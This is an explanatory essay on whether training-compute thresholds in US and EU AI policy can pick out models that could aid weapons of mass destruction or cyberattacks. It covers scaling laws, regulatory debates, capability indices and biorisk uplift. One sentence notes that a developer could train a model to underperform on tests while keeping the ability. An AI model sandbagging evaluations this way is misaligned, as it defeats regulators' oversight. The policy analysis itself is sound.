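# Can training compute alone identify AI models that could enable weapons of mass destruction or catastrophic cyberattacks?

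## What compute thresholds measure and the dangers they are meant to catch

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. The thresholds discussed here are for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. Governments began using them in AI policy in 2023, when a United States executive order set one at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25 a year later. Governments adopted these thresholds partly because officials worried that very large training runs might produce models that help people build biological or chemical weapons or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, and they wanted to learn about those models early.

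That worry is about what a model can do, but a compute threshold measures how much computation went into training it. Inferring the danger from the compute takes several steps, and each step can fail separately.

### What the number counts

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A threshold concerns a total number of FLOP, which is easy to confuse with the FLOP per second that chip makers use to quote speeds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. More than half a million of those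 chips would have to run at that speed for the same week to reach 10^26 FLOP, and in practice chips fall short of their rated speed.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama models, divides training into two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and in doing so acquires much of its knowledge of the world. Post-training is all the training after that, in which Meta's engineers tuned the model to follow instructions and match human preferences, and worked on particular skills such as coding and using software tools. Once a model is in service, each answer takes further computation, called inference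 compute, which does not count towards training compute.

For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. The estimate is convenient because it needs only two figures, N and D, but it leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, including some that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once.

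Take Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, which is almost four times the European threshold and well below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens.

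In the rest of this table, the rows for the three older models come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and the rows for Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large come from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
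| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in total | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Training compute differs from model size because it also depends on how much text a model is trained on. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but the two took nearly the same amount of compute because Chinchilla's developers trained it on about four times as much text. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times as much compute. A capable small model therefore doesn't prove that compute has stopped mattering, since it may have taken a lot of compute to train.

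Whether Trinity Large falls above or below the European threshold depends on which parameters are counted. The model is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. *UberWeb* counts only the 13 billion parameters that are active for any one token, which puts the model below the threshold. Using all 400 billion in the formula gives about 4 × 10^25, which is above it. The lower figure is closer to the literal number of operations, since idle parameters do no arithmetic, but a rule has to specify which parameters to count.

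A compute threshold also has to specify which stages of development count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of data) usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. The EU's law instead counts the compute for everything developers do to improve a model before deployment, including generating artificial training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that no agreed standard of measurement exists.

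Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a roughly seventyfold increase with each generation. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that chip time cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26. They based these estimates on a rental price they called optimistic, and left out salaries and earlier experiments.

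### The two dangers

US Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

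Examples of those tasks follow in the definition. The weapons example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cyber example is powerful offensive operations in which software finds and exploits vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets. (A further example, a model that evades human control through deception, raises different questions and falls outside the present subject.)

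A model meets this definition if it would have the dangerous abilities without its safeguards, even if those safeguards stop users from reaching them. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents can therefore still meet it.

The definition also contains no amount of compute. The 10^26 figure appears in a separate section of the order as a temporary measure. Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, developers were to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data were primarily biological sequences. A model was also presumed to have potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a single-site cluster of a stated speed. Compute therefore stood in for hazardous capability, since nobody had to test whether the model could carry out a cyberattack.

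President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Under a June 2026 successor, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Director of the National Security Agency determines which models are "covered frontier models". The 2023 definition no longer has legal force, but it describes the two hazards more concretely than a phrase like "systemic risk" does.

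The usual measure of danger is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they already had, such as search engines, textbooks and colleagues. A model can answer hard biology questions and still give no uplift if a non-expert could have found the same answers in an afternoon without it.

Novices and experts need different kinds of help from a model. A novice without laboratory training needs explanation, a plan, and help when a step goes wrong, and a sufficiently knowledgeable chatbot might supply all of it. A trained virologist already has most of that, so a model would have to save her serious time or contribute something she could not have worked out herself, perhaps a design for a molecule. A tool that proposes new proteins could be valuable to her but useless to the novice, who can neither judge its output nor make anything from it.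 Helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while helping experts may increase the harm an attack can do.

The order's weapons example mentions only non-experts, but the words "such as" before the list mean it is not exhaustive, so the order could also cover models that help experts. Its cyber example doesn't specify a type of user. A model that finds and exploits security flaws itself might let a beginner launch an attack beyond their own skill or let an experienced group run many attacks at once.

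A model may need one level of general ability to help a beginner, another to help a specialist, and a third to hack competently. A single compute threshold can mark all three levels only if they happen to be close together.

### From compute to danger in four premises

The safety argument for thresholds rests on four claims:

1. More training compute gives a model more general capability.
2. More general capability brings hazardous capability with it.
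3. Hazardous capability is not available with much less compute.
4. A model's training compute can be known before its release.

Read loosely, all of them are plausible. The question is how strictly each has to hold if compute alone is to pick out the hazardous models. Write C(m) for the training compute of a model m, and H(m) for the statement that m has a hazardous capability. There would have to be some number T such that, for every model,

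H(m) if and only if C(m) > T

A harmless model with C(m) above T is a false positive, and a hazardous model with C(m) at or below T is a false negative. Compute alone identifies hazardous models to the extent that both errors are rare.

For a compute threshold T to sort models by general capability, ranking models by compute would have to give nearly the same order as ranking them by capability, at least near T and across developers with different data and methods. A rising trend across hundreds of models would not be enough, because the rule applies to individual models, which can depart from the trend. If two companies each train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and one model ends up a generation behind the other, both still fall on the same side of the threshold.

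Training compute alone could identify dangerous models only if hazardous skills also appeared at about the same level of general ability in every model. But a developer who removed virology from the training text might get a strong general model that knew little about pathogens, and one who added much more of it might get a weaker model that knew a lot about them. Biological and cyber skills would have to appear at about the same level too, or each would need its own compute threshold.

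Compute alone can identify dangerous models only if hazardous capability is out of reach at compute levels well below the threshold, T. This doesn't follow from the claim that more compute gives more capability. Even if every increase in compute raised capability, and every increase in capability brought danger, dangerous models could still exist far below T, because compute may not be the only source of capability. A threshold based on compute alone therefore assumes that a model trained with much less compute could not become dangerous by specializing in biology, using a better training method, training on a stronger model's answers (distillation), or using extra computation when it is run. This assumption would have to hold for as long as the legal threshold stays the same.

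The premise that compute is known before release is the least demanding of the four, because a developer has to settle N and D, at least roughly, before it can book the chips. The premise also requires an agreed method of counting and some assurance that the count stays meaningful after release, when other people may train the model further.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of thresholds, though their claims are weaker than the strict form of the four premises. They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk, both because misuse can do more damage and because more people come to rely on the model.

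They accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. A chain of strong correlations can produce a weaker one overall. Nobody has measured the real values for weapons risk, but suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links is linear with independent noise and has a correlation of 0.9. The correlation from end to end would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and compute would account for only about half of the variation in risk.

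The final link, from capability to risk, is the least technical. Heim and Koessler point out that the risk from a given capability depends on how many people want to do harm and have the means, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. Whether a model *could* enable a catastrophe is a question about capability, so it avoids some of these factors, but not all, because uplift depends on who is using the model and what other resources they have.

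Compute has several practical advantages as a measure. It is a single quantity that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or hardware records. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still being made and before its capabilities can be tested. Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how much computation a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also cites the concentrated supply chain for the hardware.

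Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer who wants to stay under a limit on test scores can train the model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability, but one who cuts compute and uses the same methods gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better methods lower the compute needed for a given result, but they regard this as ordinary progress in the field rather than evasion. Such progress could still allow a dangerous model to fall below the threshold.

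They therefore conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The protective measures it then has to take should depend mainly on the test results. They allow some precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. In general, they think a crude measure should trigger only cheap and provisional requirements. They compare this approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks. Regulators use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine, not as proof that a platform is harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also says, more bluntly, that compute thresholds should not define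 the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

So under the leading defence of compute thresholds, compute alone cannot identify the hazardous models, but it can produce a list of candidates for testing. The links from compute to capability to hazard can then be fairly loose, because false positives are tolerable if testing can clear harmless models afterwards. False negatives are as bad as before, since a model below the threshold is never tested. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave them partly to other kinds of regulation.

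Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary written when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, argues that the frontier language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first. If that is right, monitoring the largest training runs gives warning even though models trained with less compute catch up later. But the argument gives no reason to think that a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP will always require that much compute.

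### Hooker's objection

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came from Hooker (2024), then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that thresholds in their existing form will probably fail to reduce risk. Cohere drew on her essay for a policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

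Part of her case is that better data, training methods and model design now produce much of the improvement that used to come from extra compute. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. But this comparison sorts models by parameters rather than compute, and developers have been training small models on far more text than before, as the Qwen3-8B row in the table shows. Some of the apparent efficiency gain therefore comes from training smaller models with more compute, though how much would need to be measured.

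Her point about prediction seems harder to answer. Researchers can forecast fairly well how loss falls as compute rises, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities appear at which scale, and a threshold for weapons risk depends on the second kind of forecast. Hooker notes that neither the American nor the European authorities explained why they chose 10^26 or 10^25 over another number. A precautionary regulator can reply that nobody has experience with models above the threshold, so nobody knows what to expect from them, and Heim and Koessler say something close to this. But on that reasoning, the number depends on when the rule was written rather than on anything about biology or hacking.

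Other parts of the essay bear less on mass-casualty weapons. Hooker observes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, and that these effects are visible far below 10^25 FLOP. This is a fair criticism of a law that claims to address AI risk in general, but it has little bearing on pathogens. She also notes that two models with equal compute may carry unequal risk if only one has had safety training. This is true of the risk to the public, but it makes no difference under Executive Order 14110, because the order's definition of a dangerous model applies with or without safeguards.

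In reply, Heim and Koessler grant that Hooker identifies relevant challenges, but they find that she overlooks what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still takes Hooker's thesis as its starting point, and it lists extra inference compute, distillation and cheap fine-tuning among the ways a model below the threshold can become more capable. All of these challenge the claim that a dangerous model needs a minimum amount of training compute.

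The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests, because neither wants compute to be the only test. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one that picks out roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. The index would include tests for specific dangers, such as biological risk, and could include compute. The two sides still disagree about whether compute can safely be the only initial test.

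The answer depends on how one weighs false positives against false negatives. A false positive means some paperwork and a round of testing for the developer, and it takes up a regulator's time. This burden grows as training gets cheaper and more models cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A false negative has no visible effect until someone misuses the model, but for these hazards the harm could then be enormous. This is a reason to set the threshold low, as long as crossing it triggers only modest duties.

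Raising the threshold T can miss more hazardous models, while lowering it can capture more harmless ones. No value of T avoids both errors unless hazardous models cluster at high compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP. A general threshold at that level would cover GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, yet Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, mention only one biological model estimated to have used that much compute.

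## How well training compute predicts general capability

The safety argument for compute thresholds starts from the claim that more training compute makes a model more generally capable. Much of the evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to finished training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. Scaling laws predict very accurately how much error a model will make when guessing the next piece of text. They are less reliable for predicting which problems the model will be able to solve, and even less reliable for ranking models from different companies.

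### The scaling law for prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when the model was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong. Researchers average it over a large body of text. The best-known formula for the average comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the DeepMind researchers who introduced Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

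L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word of a sentence isn't always predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers find the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choosing the values that best fit the measured losses.

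If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would roughly halve the second term, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5, and leave the other two terms unchanged. A developer who kept adding parameters without adding text would bring the loss closer to E + B/D^β but never below it.

Training compute comes in through C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can have more parameters only by using less text. The loss is lowest at the point where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost, which is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Putting that condition back into the formula gives the lowest loss that an amount of compute can buy:

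L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant that depends on A, B, α and β. If α and β were both 0.3, γ would be 0.15, and each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 29% of the remaining loss above E.

This curve assumes that the developer has balanced the number of parameters and the amount of training text well. DeepMind's Gopher had too many parameters for its text, which is why Chinchilla did better on almost the same compute. The constants also depend on the data, model design and training method, so the law is best at predicting a developer's next model when the developer keeps these the same and uses more compute.

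Average loss covers everything in the text, from punctuation to organic chemistry. A model can lower it by getting slightly better at predicting common phrases, without learning any chemistry. The formula has no term for success at any specific task.

### From prediction error to test scores

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous skills appeared this way, a developer could train a series of harmless models and get no warning that the next one would be dangerous.

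Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test asks for a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on each token are independent, a model that gets 50% of tokens right passes about 0.1% of the questions. The pass rate rises to 11% at 80% token accuracy, 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. Token accuracy can therefore improve steadily while the pass rate stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests make this worse, since a model with a true pass rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

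The reply explains the shape of the curve, but some jumps are still real in practice. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, so all-or-nothing scoring is right for tasks like that. For those tasks, a forecaster has to predict where on the steep part of the curve the next model will land.

Smoother scoring didn't solve the forecasting problem either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where multiple-choice tests lose predictability. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), they followed the calculation for each question from the log-probability a model gives the right answer to the model's final mark.

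On one science benchmark, that log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the right answer's probability with those of the wrong choices then reduced that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is split evenly among the three wrong options, but incorrectly if all of it falls on one. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change as the model grows, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that these changes don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. Their models had at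 most 13 billion parameters, so the study identifies a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in frontier models.

### Forecasts since 2025

Forecasting has improved since then. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports using a scaling law fitted to low-compute models to predict how often the highest-compute model would solve a set of problems. The forecasts were useful when the low-compute models came within a factor of about 100 of the target model's compute. When the law was fitted only to models further below the target, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. On that evidence, a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP could learn something from its own runs of 10^24 FLOP but little from runs of 10^22 FLOP.

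*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training FLOP. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions whether any single formula can fit all tasks, because some improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse. It instead uses a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped scaling law. Both errors are small, but the network's forecasts require repeated testing of the model during training.

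In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the best models at each level of compute rather than typical ones. Using about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because a compute threshold is safe only if even the best models below it can't do much.

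They then checked whether a limit fitted to one period's models held for the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, newer models repeatedly exceeded the limit. Most of the periods lasted only three months, whereas a legal threshold has to last for years, but the pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026.

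For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the mathematics problems rose from 0.03 to 0.94 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, rose only from 0.15 to 0.52. (These figures hold the number of parameters fixed, so part of the gain may come from training on more text.) Small models can now be good at mathematics, but broad factual knowledge still seems to need scale. How well a threshold works for a hazardous skill will depend a good deal on whether that skill is more like mathematics or factual knowledge.

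### The "Secret Sauce" study

How far scores rise with compute is a separate question from whether compute explains the differences between one company's models and another's. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examine the second question in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and they added well-known closed models from other sources. They calculated each model's training compute as 6ND and measured capability by its MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing. They left out reasoning models, which do much of their work when they are used, because the data don't record that computation.

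Their regression has this form, where y is the corrected score:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps the equation from predicting scores above 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

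The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by b converts it to an equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. For example, Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, and 10^(1.41/0.79) is about 60, so the baseline group of small developers would have needed about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score.

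Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects about 14%, and differences between individual models 47%. Mertens and colleagues give 14–18% as the headline range for developer effects, though the figure reached 34% in some narrower samples. The most efficient developer was 61 times as efficient as the baseline group, an advantage that shows up mainly in smaller models. Within the same company, after allowing for release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach a given score.

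Compute mattered far more at the top of the rankings. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. In the regression, extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's developer advantage 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. By the same accounting, compute was responsible for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80–90%.

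If reaching the frontier takes enormous compute, a company that wants the best model of the day has to exceed a compute threshold, and a regulator watching the largest training runs will see new capabilities arrive. But the spread in efficiency means that capable models can also fall below the threshold. If the 41-fold spread held at larger scales, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute major developers needed to reach one modest score had fallen fiftyfold.

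The frontier figure depends on some uncertain inputs. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies roughly 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth as much. With the lower figure and the same value of b, compute's contribution falls from 2.9, which is more than the entire rise of 2.5, to about 2.1, which is still most of it.

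Mertens and colleagues anticipated this worry and repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best of the last period, and compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5. But the study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which implies about 700 billion parameters for about 15 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, and only about 37 billion of its parameters are active for any one token. Counting only those gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the forum post's figure for a later DeepSeek model of the same design. Compute's contribution would then be under 0.5, out of a rise of about 1.8, so the repeated analysis is less reassuring than it looks, although a proper correction would require rerunning the whole regression.

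### Compute, release date and the choice of test

Even with perfect data, a regression like this can't fully separate the effect of compute from the effects of other things that tend to increase with it. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, and newer models benefit from better methods. The study compares models within three periods of nine months to a year, so compute and methods could both have improved within each period. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with shorter periods and with a smooth monthly trend, so this is probably not a serious problem. Differences in effort are harder to rule out. If a company saves its best data and engineers for its biggest run, their effect would be counted as an effect of compute.

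Meta came closer to a controlled experiment in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The releases spanned eight months, so its methods can't have changed much. In the newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to those models and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 performed on or above the trend. This is decent evidence that more compute raises capability when training methods stay roughly the same, but it doesn't help to rank models trained with different methods.

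The measured effect of compute was weaker among large models, which are the ones thresholds are meant for. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median and found that ten times the compute tripled the odds among the smaller half but multiplied them by only 1.6 among the larger half. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models could explain some of the difference. Compute still sorts models fairly well over a range of a thousandfold or more, but a regulator deciding between 10^25 and 10^26 is working within a tenfold range.

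Using MMLU-Pro probably also favours compute, since it tests broad knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues found to depend most on scale. When Mertens and colleagues switched to competition mathematics, the efficiency gap between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and compute's share of frontier performance was 73–75%. Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to three underlying factors, only one of which rose clearly with compute.

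### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader yardstick than any one exam. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and combines scores from about 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the formula, here with different letters:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(s_b × (θ_m − d_b))

θ_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty and s_b is how steeply scores climb around that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, which lets it compare an old model with a new one that has taken harder tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score while being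 very capable in its own field.

Training compute isn't an input to the index, so the two can be compared. The scores and intervals below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are the forum post's estimates, and the figure for GPT-4 is Forethought's.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (interval) |
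|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 104.0 (82.3–109.5) |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 111.0 (89.9–116.4) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 (114.7–131.0) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3–6 × 10^26 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 3 × 10^24 | 140.4 (136.4–142.4) |
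| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150 (fixed) |

Seven hand-picked models are weak evidence, but in this list the scores rise in exact order of release date and not in order of compute. The oddest case is Kimi K2, which is not a reasoning model and scores about the same as GPT-4.5, though its developers seem to have used less than a hundredth of the compute. (In the edition of the index behind *Interpreting ECI*, the two models' order is reversed, with GPT-4.5 ahead by 136.5 to 134.9.) A fuller comparison would need compute figures that the companies don't release. Epoch AI's staff, replying to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, noted that such data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

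GPT-5 is the better-known exception, because it comes from the same company as GPT-4.5. OpenAI had raised compute steeply with each earlier generation of GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that reasoning training on a smaller model gave better returns, and competition left it little time to try the same training on a larger model.

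GPT-5 nevertheless scores about 13 points higher on the index than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by about 11 points, which took OpenAI two years and at least ten times the compute. On a mock version of a US school mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and GPT-5 scored 91%, though one would expect reasoning training to help most in mathematics.

OpenAI hasn't published training compute figures for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's comparison is an inference, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also raises the possibility that a larger model wrote training text for a smaller one. The EU's method counts that compute toward the smaller model's total, so by that measure the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 could be narrower than Epoch AI estimates.

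At face value, the pair shows that compute can rank two models from one developer, six months apart, in the wrong order by a wide margin. This leads to a false negative only if the threshold falls between their compute levels and the better model is hazardous.

Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind argue in a joint post that compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act and has been getting worse since. They still expect that frontier capabilities "will likely continue to arise at the top of compute spend", which is also the main claim of Transformer's defence of thresholds. The record up to September 2025 only partly supports that claim. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released after GPT-4 in that period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meanwhile, the largest training runs were growing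 about fivefold a year, and some of the models they produced, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller competitors. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, most of the leading models used less than 6 × 10^25, so a regulator watching only runs above 10^26 would have missed them.

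## Language models and biological or chemical weapons

Even if training compute ranked models perfectly by general capability, it would identify the dangerous ones only if dangerous skills rose with general capability. Researchers have looked for this link in biological weapons in two ways. Some ask models questions about pathogens and laboratory work, and models now beat experts on these tests by a wide margin. Others give models to untrained people and measure how much better they do. In the largest laboratory trial, people with access to models completed the work about as often as people without it.

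### How a model could help

A chatbot can explain documents that a novice could find with a search engine but might not understand. It can also put the stages of a project in order and answer follow-up questions. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biosecurity tests, calls this a stark difference from search, because the user gets one assembled answer instead of hunting for the pieces and probably failing.

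Help with troubleshooting may matter more than textbook knowledge. Biology experiments often fail, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes working out why, and what to change, as a skill that can't be learned from a textbook alone. A novice could ask a chatbot what went wrong by describing the failure or uploading a photograph. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment over many steps, could also do some of the computer work.

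Most of the remaining work is physical. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that models help with research and planning but much less with laboratory steps that require practised manual skill. She adds that each step depends on the ones before it. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is under 1%, so she expects an unskilled person to fail even with a model's help.

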